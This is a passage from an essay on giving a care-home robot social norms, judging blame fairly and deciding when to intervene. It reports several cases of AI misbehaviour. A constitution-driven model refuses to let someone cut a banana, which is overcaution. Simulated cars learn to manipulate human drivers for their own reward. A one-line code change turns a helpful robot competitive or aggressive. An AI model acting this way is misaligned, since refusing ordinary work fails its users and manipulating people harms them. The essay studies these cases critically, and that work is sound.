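Malle and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid in which designers install a starting set of legal, moral and social norms for the robot's role, and the robot updates it through instruction, observation and questions. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a similar design, a simulated robot that reminds a resident to take her medicine. The robot has two fixed rules, to obey the resident and to report any dose she said she would take but didn't. It also stores cases on which an experienced care practitioner gave an opinion. In a new situation, it looks up the three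 most similar cases, and it may break a rule if the practitioner's opinions support that and the risk is acceptable. When staff think it has made a mistake, they can find the cases that led to it and correct them.

### How sure the robot can be

A robot that learns norms from several people will get different answers. Suppose it must decide whether staff may carry a resident's tablets in a pocket. A notice in the medicine room forbids it, but the notice is old, so the robot assigns a weight of 0.6 to "forbidden" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. A care worker says pockets are fine, but the robot isn't sure how well she knows the rules, so it assigns 0.5 to "permitted" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted.

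Dempster–Shafer theory is a branch of mathematics for combining evidence of this sort. Unlike ordinary probability, it lets a robot leave weight uncommitted instead of dividing it between the possible answers. Dempster's original rule multiplies the weights of the two sources:

| | Care worker: permitted (0.5) | Care worker: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice: forbidden (0.6)** | contradiction, 0.30 | forbidden, 0.30 |
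| **Notice: uncommitted (0.4)** | permitted, 0.20 | uncommitted, 0.20 |

The rule then discards the contradiction and divides each remaining weight by their total, 0.70. This gives 0.43 to "forbidden" and 0.29 to "permitted", and leaves 0.29 uncommitted. The robot's belief in "forbidden" is the weight committed to it, 0.43. Its plausibility is 1 minus the weight committed against it, 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The interval for "forbidden" therefore runs from 0.43 to 0.71, and its width is the uncommitted weight.

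Sarathy and colleagues use a later rule, designed to deal better with conflicting evidence and to give what the robot already knows some inertia. The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the belief that the latest observation supports, and plausibility works the same way:

- new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief from the observation
- new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility from the observation

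The weights p₁ and p₂ add to 1, so if p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.2. The robot starts with no evidence and an interval from 0 to 1. It asks a nurse whether pocketing tablets is forbidden. She says yes, which counts as 1 in both lines, and the interval becomes 0.2 to 1. A second nurse says no, which counts as 0, and the interval becomes 0.16 to 0.8. If they had answered in the opposite order, it would be 0.2 to 0.84. The latest answer counts for slightly more, which is useful when norms change.

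The centre of the interval estimates how far people endorse the norm, and the width reflects how little evidence the robot has, not how much people disagree. Sarathy and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot that moved from a library into a boardroom, using 360 people's answers about what is permitted in various places. Only 42% of people had said that talking is permitted in the library, and the robot arrived at an interval of 0.27 to 0.64. Everyone had said that talking is permitted in the boardroom, and the robot arrived at 0.62 to 1. Both intervals are about 0.37 wide, though people were divided about the library and unanimous about the boardroom. The robot had no data on using computers in the boardroom, so that interval stayed at 0 to 1.

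A narrow interval can also be wrong. A second simulated robot was unsure which room it was in when it was near the doorway, so it counted some observations towards both rooms. Its final interval for talking in the library was 0.57 to 0.78, which was narrower than the first robot's but excluded the true value of 0.42.

If the interval is wide, a robot that intervenes should ask more people before it criticises anyone. If the interval is narrow and near the middle, asking more people won't help because the staff really do disagree, so somebody with authority has to decide.

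### Principles in ordinary language

When roboticists were asked in 2009 why they did not build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into their machines, they answered that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed this obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "constitution" to mean a set of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of a model's prompt. The model then checks whether an instruction to the robot violates the rules.

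The Google DeepMind team had models write most of the rules. They took ordinary photographs of homes and offices, asked a model to propose something dangerous to add, such as a chainsaw on the table, and had an image generator add it. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, and a rule against the bad ones. The team also merged thousands of these rules into shorter lists and had a model amend them by repeatedly inventing a situation in which a rule goes wrong and rewriting the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended version refers to minimising harm.

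Sermanet and colleagues argue for writing rules down even when a model knows enough to write them itself. Their reasons are that some models know less, particularly the small, fast ones that suit robots, and that people can read a written rule, change it and cite it when something goes wrong. Specific rules also rely less on the model's own values. When the researchers told a model to treat good as bad, a constitution that appealed to what a good person would do lost much of its effect. A rule like "do not exit the fenced area" would be much harder to corrupt because it doesn't mention goodness.

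Specific rules become long, however. Ten rounds of amendment lengthened one list of 128 rules from about 12,500 characters to about 298,000. The amended list matched human judgements best on the team's own benchmark, but no care-home manager will read it, which undermines one of the main reasons for writing rules down.

A robot also has to interpret the written rules it is given. In a live test, the model refused to let somebody cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing, an objection the researchers count as a moral judgement rather than a mistake. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even people struggle to interpret rules consistently, and suggests that AI agents may find it harder.

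Under one of the generated constitutions, the robot must follow instructions carefully, report concerns to the right staff, respect people's privacy and avoid assuming a cause without enough evidence. These rules all apply to the case of the man with the tablets, and they conflict. Safety and well-being come first, but the rules are not otherwise ranked, so the model would have to decide how much each one matters. The rules also govern the robot's own conduct. To object to someone else's conduct, the robot needs the norms that apply to a care worker, who is allowed to handle medicine that the robot may not touch.

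Vision-language-action models, a newer kind of robot model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, make it harder to give a robot norms. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents Google DeepMind's latest. It came out in November 2026 alongside a test of whether users can trick robots into unsafe acts (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, object that many such systems offer few ways to state what a robot must not do or to check that it complies. They want to combine learned skills with explicit constraints that a machine can verify. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a framework that lets people add such constraints by speaking to the robot while it works, though vague instructions remain hard to match to camera images.

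This is close to the hybrid that Malle and colleagues recommended in 2019. The care home's robot would have a short list of hard rules about medicine, written in a form that can be checked, and a language model would interpret everything that can't be written that way.

### Whose norms?

All these methods need somebody to say which norms are right. Malle and colleagues give this role to the community in which the robot works, whose members will teach it. They admit that some teachers will be bad, and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse. But they say that children face the same problem, and that "we must trust human communities" to make up for the failings of some teachers.

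That is a fair answer when one care worker tells the robot that pocketing tablets is fine and nine others say it isn't, but it fails when the nine agree with him. A norm, as defined, need not be just, so a rule that staff ignore a difficult resident's bell would qualify if enough of them followed it and expected each other to do the same. A robot that learned its norms accurately on such a ward would defend the practice, and might rebuke the one nurse who answered the bell.

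Communities also disagree about norms even when no one is corrupt. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal constitution because legal and cultural contexts differ. Ramanayake and Nallur add that imposing a majority's values on a group with a different culture can be wrong.

One remedy is participatory design, in which the people the robot will affect help choose its norms. Written constitutions suit this well, since residents and families can read a draft and strike out parts of it, provided the company that sells the robot lets them. Participatory design can be expensive. Ramanayake and Nallur cite a proposal for self-driving cars that would need nearly 200 rules and a nationwide consultation. A single care home could manage with a few meetings, but residents with advanced dementia could not easily take part. Those who did take part could still vote to override one woman's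 refusal of her tablets.

Ramanayake and Nallur's own remedy is to make the robot's values adjustable. They gave their simulated robot four profiles, which differed in how much weight they put on the resident's autonomy, her well-being and avoiding risk. They ran six cases in which a resident keeps promising to take her medicine but doesn't. When she had missed no earlier doses and the medicine was minor, such as a painkiller, the robot's response depended on its profile. With the profile that favoured well-being, it eventually called a care worker. With the two that gave more weight to autonomy, it reminded her a few times and then just recorded the missed dose. With the cautious profile, it kept reminding her.

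In the three riskiest cases, such as a missed dose of insulin, all four profiles alerted the care worker. This works like a minimum level of protection that no setting can remove, and it answers part of the objection about unjust communities. A home could tune its robot to respect residents' choices, but not to ignore a medical emergency.

The floor was also somebody's choice, since it came from the designers' reporting rule and one practitioner's opinions. People who agree that there should be a floor can still disagree about how high it should be. Two ethicists who rated the robot's behaviour mostly found it acceptable, but one thought that the profiles favouring autonomy should have overridden the practitioner in one of those three cases, the one involving a repeatedly missed medicine of medium importance.

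They are less likely to disagree about the false entry. A resident might reasonably choose how often the robot reminds her, or whether it calls anyone when she skips a painkiller. But under any of the four profiles, a false record would mislead whoever decides on her next dose, so the night staff should not be able to switch off the rule against false entries.

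## Recognising a violation and judging who is to blame

A robot that has learned the norm against taking residents' medicine still has to notice when somebody breaks it and decide what to conclude about that person. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish these as judgements about events and judgements about agents. "Two of the resident's tablets went into his pocket" describes an event, whereas "he stole them" is a judgement of the man and needs a good deal more evidence.

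People find it easy to recognise a violation. Malle and colleagues cite studies in which autistic people, who often have trouble working out what others think, reliably spotted violations and could tell harm to a person from damage to property. Detecting a violation therefore doesn't seem to require theory of mind, although judging who is to blame does.

Blame also requires what Malle and colleagues call warrant. Somebody can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why, but listeners will not accept "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". Because blame can damage a person, they expect the critic to point to facts about what that person did, knew or intended. A robot that could offer only a suspicion score of 0.87 would have no warrant.

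### The path to blame

According to Malle and colleagues, people who lack information about an incident normally work through a series of questions:

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did a person cause it? If nobody did, an observer may be sad or angry but has no one to blame.
3. Did that person do it intentionally?
4. If so, for what reasons? Self-defence can remove most of the blame, while greed or revenge adds to it.
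5. If not, should the person have prevented it, and could they have? An observer blames them only if both answers are yes.

People take shortcuts in judging blame when the facts are clear. If onlookers see a teenager bump into someone, briefly hold a wallet and run off, they immediately decide whether there was a violation and who is to blame.

Malle and Scheutz illustrate the third question with a shopper: "Sharon took a t-shirt out of the store without paying." About 75% of people judge that she did so intentionally. Adding that she was homeless and needed a shirt removes the remaining doubt, because a need is a reason for doing something on purpose. If we learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before she left the fitting room, it was an accident, even though she still didn't pay.

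Malle and Scheutz use the example only to discuss intention, but the added sentence also changes what an observer should ask next. If Sharon is homeless and took the shirt on purpose, her reason matters, and many people would blame her less than someone who took it to sell. If she forgot she was wearing it, she still had a duty to pay and could have checked, so she may deserve mild blame for carelessness.

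In the care home, the camera images are enough to answer the second question and part of the third. The care worker tipped the tablets into a pocket himself, which people don't do by accident. Whether he was stealing depends on his reasons, which the camera can't record. If he was returning refused tablets, he may have broken a rule about how to carry medicine, or no rule at all.

He may also have acted on a false belief. Suppose he read yesterday's sheet and thought that the nurse had already given the resident her painkillers. The robot knows that the dose was due, and if it assumes that he knows this too, it will conclude that he stole them. To judge him fairly, it has to keep track of what he believes separately from what is true. It would then have to decide whether he should have checked the date.

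Malle and colleagues support their model with experiments from their own laboratory. Participants read about a bad event and could ask for more information. They mostly asked who or what caused it, then whether the person meant it, then why. When the researchers offered information instead, participants preferred it in the same order, even with only two seconds to decide. In another experiment, participants read sentences that most people take to describe accidents, such as "Eric broke Monica's arm". They took longer to revise their judgement when they learned that Eric had a reason than when they learned whether he could have prevented the injury, presumably because a reason made them reconsider whether he meant to do it.

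The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people often blame someone first and look for evidence afterwards. In one of his studies, participants judged a driver who had an accident while speeding home. They thought he was more the cause of it if he was hurrying to hide cocaine rather than a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that a man with cocaine to hide may well drive more carelessly, and that participants could reasonably have inferred this. Alicke's study didn't measure what they inferred. In four studies by Malle and colleagues, participants lowered their blame on hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raised it on hearing aggravating ones, which is hard to explain if they simply wanted to blame someone.

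Spellman's milder objection, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, is that people may move back and forth between the steps of judging blame, and repeat them, instead of following a fixed sequence. The tablets case seems to support this, since learning why the man took them could change the answer to the first question, whether he broke a norm.

A robot's designers don't have to settle how people reach their verdicts. The five questions are a reasonable checklist for a fair judgement, and the robot can answer them in any order as long as it can go back and change an answer. If Alicke is even partly right, though, a robot trained on people's verdicts would also learn their prejudices.

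### Predicting what people would say

Delphi is the best-known machine of that kind. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained this language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Delphi outputs "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing one to please a child.

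Delphi's output matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen before, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general language model from 2023. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple act, as the extra sentences about Sharon do. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and by the right amount in about three-quarters of cases.

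Delphi's prediction of what people would think is impressive, but it doesn't settle how to judge the man with the tablets. Delphi starts from a sentence in which somebody has already settled the facts. "Killing a bear to save a child" includes an agent, an intention and a reason. Almost anybody could correctly judge "stealing a resident's painkillers" or "returning painkillers that a resident refused", but the care-home robot doesn't know which of these describes the scene.

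Delphi's usual output is also a verdict on a type of act, which gives no grounds for blaming a particular person. Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version that combines the model's predictions with ten written moral principles and shows its reasoning. The hybrid did 3.7% better on difficult, morally charged queries and 2% worse on ordinary ones. Being able to trace the reasoning helps to warrant a judgement, but the hybrid still reasons about the sentence somebody typed in.

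Agreement with people is also a poor measure of correctness when people share a mistake. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but roughly 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. Some of these rejections may describe the world as it is, because changing "have" to "should have" cut the overall rate to 0.2%. But a robot with this bias might wrongly hold Sharon's homelessness against her and judge her more harshly than most shoppers would.

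Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts people's judgements and is not ready to guide anyone's conduct. A robot could still use a model like it to estimate how the manager would react to each possible explanation, but the robot would need another way to find out which explanation is true.

### From camera images to a verdict

Newer models can reason about norms from pictures. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and not jumping a queue. Each story was presented as text and as a four-panel comic strip. The models answered 95% of questions correctly from the text and 84% from the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% on the text and 92.5% on the comics.

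Judging the comics is much easier than judging events on a hospital ward. Six of the eight questions about each story had yes-or-no answers, and GPT-4o, which had illustrated the stories, had already picked out the four moments that mattered in each. A robot on a ward has to find such moments in hours of video in which mostly nothing is wrong.

*VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven openly available models on fifteen-second clips from American and Chinese television shows. The researchers told the models which norm was at stake and asked whether a character had followed or broken it. The best scores were 71.5 out of 100 for the American clips and 64.9 for the Chinese ones, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting violations and spotting compliance. People also found the clips hard to judge. Three trained annotators fully agreed on 54% of the American items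 and only 14% of the Chinese ones, and the researchers then filtered out less clear cases before testing the models.

Varimalla and colleagues also asked the models for evidence. On a five-point scale, evidence from what people said usually scored about 3, while evidence from faces, gestures and posture scored only a little over 2. For the American clips, one model scored 69.4 from the transcript alone and 71.5 with the video added. The care worker pocketed the tablets without speaking, so a transcript of the scene would be blank.

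Models that interpret first-person video have a known weakness in recognising silent actions. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of these models, describes a test in which a model has to choose between captions that differ by one word. An older model, LaViLa, chose the right noun 74% of the time but the right verb only 47%. A model with this weakness could recognise the cup and the tablets but fail to detect whether the man was handing them over or taking them away.

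A robot that sees an action correctly may still misjudge it. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on first-person video clips, asking what the person wearing the camera should do next and why. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the duty to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. The best model chose both the right action and the right justification 54% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Rezaei and colleagues traced more than 70% of the mistakes they examined to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. The questions were multiple-choice, however, so the models may have had less need to recognise actions for themselves.

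Inferring what people think or intend is harder to test. *FriendBench* (2026) covers a related skill, judging from a conversation whether two people know each other. The best models were as accurate as a crowd of human judges, but they made less use of visual cues, and on video they leaned towards answering "stranger". The paper mentions care monitors as one use for such models. In the care home, a resident might ask a carer she trusts to keep her tablets until after supper and later confirm the arrangement with a nod, the sort of cue these models miss.

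Most of these scores come from 2024 and 2025 models, so a robot built now would probably do better. But *FriendBench* still found the weakness with visible behaviour in July 2026. None of these tests required a model to tell a theft from a returned dose.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a much better model exists and that, to use invented figures, 10 thefts occur in 10,000 medication rounds. The robot flags 95% of the thefts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent rounds, which makes it sound like an excellent detector.

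It would flag 9.5 thefts on average. It would also flag 1% of the 9,990 innocent rounds, which is 99.9. So of about 109 flags, 9.5 would be thefts:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 0.087

A flag is 95 times as likely in a theft as in an innocent round, but innocent rounds are 999 times as common as thefts. Only about 9% of flags would therefore be correct, and the robot would flag about ten innocent colleagues for every thief it caught.

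Even if the robot flagged all ten thefts, still only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

The robot can also look for more evidence. Suppose that 60% of the thieves it flags tell it to record the dose as given, and that 2% of the innocent people it flags do the same because they are tired. Suppose the robot can also check whether the tablets are back in the medicine room by the end of the shift. Among the rounds still under suspicion, the tablets are missing in 98% of the thefts and 10% of the innocent cases.

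| Evidence | Thefts | Innocent rounds | Share that are thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot flags the round | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| The care worker also orders a false entry | 5.7 | 2.0 | 74% |
| The tablets are also missing at the end of the shift | 5.6 | 0.2 | 97% |

A robot that waited for all three pieces of evidence would be more certain, but it would miss more than four of the ten thefts. It would be sure of the others only after the resident had spent the evening in pain.

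New evidence helps only if it isn't prone to the same errors as the old. A second model that watches the same video will probably misread the same awkward hand movement. If the robot flags a care worker every night because he carries refused tablets in his pocket, it is repeating one error, and the extra flags don't strengthen the case against him.

The robot could also focus on rounds where theft is more common. If all ten thefts happen in the 1,000 rounds that involve strong opioids, about half of the flags in those rounds would be correct. Suspecting certain people from the start, such as temporary staff, uses similar arithmetic but is much harder to defend, because a temporary worker who has stolen nothing could reasonably object to starting every shift as a suspect. Malle and colleagues note that people do take this shortcut and assume that members of a rival group always mean harm.

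The robot can avoid much of the problem by reporting the event instead of judging the man. Suppose that staff leave with a resident's tablets in 200 of the 10,000 rounds, nearly always for innocent reasons. A camera system with the same error rates would correctly flag 190 of these rounds and wrongly flag 98 others, so 66% of its flags would be right. The robot often has enough evidence to report that the tablets left the room, but usually not enough to call the man a thief.

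How sure a robot must be before it blames anybody depends partly on the community. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities set standards of evidence for blame because criticism can harm the critic, the person criticised and everyone around them. A care home would have to set such a standard for its robot and decide separately what the robot should do when it flags a possible violation on weaker evidence.

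### Does a judge need feelings?

A robot that did all this well would still feel nothing about the resident's pain. Some psychologists think that moral judgement depends largely on emotion. Jonathan Haidt argues that people usually sense that something is wrong and reason about it afterwards. Joshua Greene argues that quick emotional reactions make people reject acts such as physically harming one person to save several. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotion, accept such acts more often than other people do. If losing emotion changes people's verdicts, a robot without emotion might reach verdicts that most people find repugnant.

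Malle and Scheutz reply that nobody has shown that moral judgement requires emotion. Emotion may only mark an event as important, prompt people to look for the cause, or even bias them towards blaming somebody. In their view, moral judgement depends on responding to the right information, such as how serious the violation was, who caused it and whether they meant to. If a robot responds to these facts much as people do, its lack of feeling matters little.

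*A Theory of Blame* offers some evidence for this. Psychopaths, who don't react emotionally to other people's distress, and patients with the brain damage described above can still recognise violations and tell one kind from another. But these findings are mostly about detecting events, so they don't show that people can blame fairly without emotion. The evidence on the other side has a similar gap. Haidt's approach rests largely on stories in which it is obvious who acted and why, and participants said whether the act was wrong, not how much the person was to blame.

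Psychopaths also recognise norms without caring about them, which suggests that emotion may matter more for acting on a judgement than for reaching it. Michael LaChat, an earlier writer on machine morality, argued that a moral robot would need empathy, the ability to feel others' pain. Malle and Scheutz answer that people value empathy because it leads to decisions that reduce pain. They argue that few people would say a robot had acted immorally if it reached the same decisions by paying close attention to how people are doing.

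This reply is good but limited, because it depends on the robot having the sensitivity that Malle and Scheutz describe. A carer who winces when a resident grimaces has noticed something that the models in *VideoNorms* and *FriendBench* often missed. A robot without feelings would have to get that information another way.

Malle and Scheutz expect problems when the robot voices criticism, because people want a critic's concern to match the offence. A robot that reported a blow to a child's face in a flat tone could upset the listener, even if every word was correct.

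## Deciding when to step in

A robot that puts the chance of theft at 9% still has to choose whether to speak, fetch somebody or carry on with its trays. A forecast of what the care worker will do if the robot carries on covers only one of those choices. Asking him about the tablets is worthwhile if he would then put them back, but it could make matters worse if he would make up an excuse and hide the next pair better. The robot therefore needs a separate forecast for each response it is considering, including silence.

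### Predicting the effect of the robot's own act

Self-driving cars raise the same problem in a simpler form. A car that predicts where other drivers are going and keeps out of their way may never get onto a busy motorway, because no gap opens until somebody makes room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car predict how a driver would respond to each manoeuvre it might make. Anca Dragan, a co-author, sets out the calculation in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017):

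1. The car considers a possible plan, such as edging into the next lane.
2. It works out what the other driver would do if she took that plan as given and did what was best for herself.
3. It scores the combined result by its own objectives.
4. It does the same for other plans, carries out the first step of the best one, looks at what has happened and plans again.

In symbols, u_R is the robot's plan, u_H is the person's, and R_R and R_H are the total rewards each receives:

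- u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)
- u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

A robot that only predicts would replace u_H*(u_R) with a single fixed forecast, as if the person would do the same thing whatever the robot did.

The car developed signals that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a crossing so that they would go first. In a driving simulator, it earned significantly more reward than a car that treated people as obstacles. But the reward was the car's own, and a driver who braked for it may have gained nothing. A care-home robot that planned this way and was rewarded for finishing its round quickly might learn which remarks get staff out of its path.

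The method also depends on a correct model of the person. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a car that gives up a merge when the other driver seems distracted, presumably because a driver who has not noticed the car won't brake for it.

A robot's influence can also fade as people get used to it. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 20 people drive a simulated car alongside an autonomous one, 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection with each of three control programs. A program designed for drivers who always react in the same way influenced them at first, but they learned to get round it. A program designed for drivers who adapt kept slowing them down, and they found it harder to predict. In a companion study with 11 people,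 a drone kept its right of way more often when it randomly varied how close a person could come before it backed off. Such unpredictability would suit a care home badly, because staff can fairly expect to know in advance what their robot will object to.

Language models seem worse at judging the effects of an action than the danger itself. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, turned hospital injury reports into short scenarios with multiple-choice questions. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could point to him and tell her. Three leading models of 2025 identified the likely injury 92% of the time on average, but the best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%.

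A robot can correctly predict how a person would respond to one action and then take a different one. *CARE* (2026), a paper on robots that carry loads under human guidance, points out that safety software may alter a command after the robot has predicted the person's response to it. Similarly, a care robot might predict the effect of a blunt question, but a politeness filter might then reword the question before the robot asks it.

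### Simulating the options and scoring them

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a small robot that makes such forecasts in order to help somebody. Two buttons lie on the floor of an arena, one right and one wrong. The robot, a 60-centimetre humanoid called Nao, knows which is which. The "human", played by a second Nao, does not. About once a second, a program called the Ethical Layer goes through five steps:

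1. It lists five options: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right-hand one, point to the left or point to the right.
2. It infers from the human's direction of movement which button she is heading for.
3. It simulates each option, on the assumptions that she will go wherever the robot points and that both will stop if they come within half a metre of each other.
4. It scores the place where she would end up.
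5. It enforces the option with the highest score, provided the highest and lowest differ by more than 0.2.

The score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is her final distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is 0.08 if she ends up on the wrong button and almost 1 if she ends up a metre or more away. The robot waved its arms to point out the correct button when she headed for the wrong one, and didn't intervene when she was already going the right way.

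The formula scores only her final position, so it barely distinguishes advice from obstruction. If the robot reached the wrong button first, she would stop half a metre short of it, and that outcome scores 0.92, nearly as much as pointing. A care robot would need an extra term for how it got her there.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that sets whose outcome counts:

| Robot | What the score counts | What it did |
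|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The human's outcome | Pointed to the correct button when she headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | The robot's own outcome | Went to the correct button itself, whatever she did |
| Aggressive | The human's outcome with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button when she headed for the correct one |

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building an ethical robot also makes an unethical one easier to build. A robot could check its rules against a secure server before it starts, but they doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and they look to legislation instead. Their experiment shows that the same ability to predict people can serve opposite aims. It is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could corrupt a finished product, because they were changing their own code.

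The helpful robot's task was also easy. The second Nao was programmed to follow its pointing, and nobody else's interests were at stake. In the care home, the designer would have to decide whether "the human" in the formula is the care worker or the resident. If the score counted only the care worker's outcome, the robot might warn him that the nurse was coming.

### Rules for interrupting a patient and a carer

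A robot can also decide when to step in without simulating anything. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes one designed for people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face so much that carers misread what a patient feels. The design adapts an earlier "ethical governor", built to stop a military robot from using lethal force unlawfully. The military version only had to allow or forbid a shot, whereas a mediator has to choose a useful action.

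The governor turns data from microphones, a camera and a pressure sensor in the patient's chair into true-or-false statements, and compares these with six rules based mostly on clinical manuals. It intervenes if the patient shouts, keeps swearing, interrupts, stays silent too long or leaves the chair before the session ends, or if either person is at risk. To detect shouting, it measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes, then checks whether the patient's voice stays above that average by a set margin for a set time. The delay keeps the robot from reacting to a single exclamation. But a patient who arrives angry will raise the average and then have to shout louder to trigger the rule.

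If several rules apply at once, the robot puts safety first, as an expert in occupational therapy advised. It then picks a sentence, such as "Let's calm down now", and a gesture to go with it. If the same violation continues, it drops that response and tries another. It does not predict how the patient will react, so it can identify a bad response only by using it.

Five of the six rules apply only to the patient's behaviour. Shim and Arkin want to protect the dignity of both people, yet a carer who mocked a patient would break none of the rules unless she put somebody at risk. The expert asked for responses that don't blame patients, which would make the robot kinder, but it still wouldn't monitor the carer. In a later design by Pettinati and Arkin (2018), the robot watches both people for signs of trouble, for example when one person raises her voice and the other withdraws. Doing nothing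 is also one of the interventions it can select.

Shim's project summary, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes how the team put the system on a humanoid robot and showed videos of it to people aged 60 or over. Torres (2017) reports in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?* that nine people took part. They liked the safety rule but objected to the robot's commanding tone and to its judging patients, and they asked whether both parties would have consented to a robot mediator. Their objections are useful to a designer, but reactions to a video can't show whether an interruption would calm an actual quarrel.

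### Asking, accusing or staying silent

The Ethical Layer treats its prediction of the human's destination as certain, and the governor treats a rule as either broken or not. A robot that cannot determine whether someone is a thief can instead weigh each possible response by the probability that the response is right.

Suppose each of the robot's options is scored by how much better or worse things turn out than if it had kept quiet, so silence scores zero. With invented values, accusing the care worker scores 100 if he is stealing and −50 if he isn't. Asking a neutral question scores 60 if he is stealing, because he may put the tablets back, and −1 if he isn't.

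| Response | If he is stealing (9%) | If he is innocent (91%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse | +100 | −50 | 0.09 × 100 − 0.91 × 50 = −36.5 |
| Ask | +60 | −1 | 0.09 × 60 − 0.91 × 1 ≈ +4.5 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should ask. If p is the probability that he is stealing, accusing is worth 150p − 50 points and asking is worth 61p − 1. Accusing beats asking only when p is above 49/89, or about 55%, but it beats silence when p is above 33%. If the designer left asking off the list of options, the robot would therefore accuse someone who was 40% likely to be stealing, which is worth 10 points, when asking would have been worth 23.

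These results depend on the values, and nobody can read the values off a camera:

| Change to the values | Asking beats silence above | Accusing beats asking above | Best response at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 55% | Ask |
| A false accusation costs 200 | 1.6% | 83% | Ask |
| A needless question costs 10 | 14% | 50% | Stay silent |
| A question to a thief is worth only 20 | 4.8% | 38% | Ask |

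Rating the harm of a needless question at 10 is plausible, because most of the people questioned would be innocent, and being asked every night would be insulting even if a single question is trivial.

If the care worker then orders a false entry and the chance of theft rises to 74%, accusing him scores higher than questioning him under the original values, by 61 points to 44. If a false accusation counts as a loss of 200 points, questioning him scores higher, by 44 to 22. The two calculations differ only in how bad it is to call an honest man a thief, so better detection would not settle the matter. The manager, the night staff and the residents' families would probably judge that harm differently. *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms*, written by Draper and Sorell for a European care-robot project, proposes values for assessing such robots, including autonomy, safety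 and privacy. A designer can use such a list to decide what to count, but would still have to decide how much privacy a given amount of safety is worth.

Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think an employee has a right not to face an accusation based on probabilities, whatever the expected values are. A designer can respect that by ruling out accusations and using expected values to choose among the remaining responses.

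Asking also gives the robot evidence. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go through. The car learned more about other drivers this way than by watching alone. Suppose that 70% of thieves and 5% of innocent people would answer the robot evasively. An evasive answer would then raise the probability of theft from 9% to 58%. The robot would need real data on how often each group answers evasively, though, because innocent people may also be curt with a machine that questions them.

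### When to hand over to a human

A robot can sometimes act without knowing what the person intends. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) describes a robot that keeps a list of the person's plausible intentions. It goes ahead if they all call for the same action and otherwise asks for help. For example, a robot sorting objects does not need to know whether somebody means "vegetables" or "produce" if the object goes in the same bin either way.

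The order to record that the dose was given is a case of this kind. The resident has not taken the tablets, whatever the care worker's reason for pocketing them, so the robot should refuse to make the entry. How it should deal with the care worker depends on his reason, so the nurse in charge should decide that.

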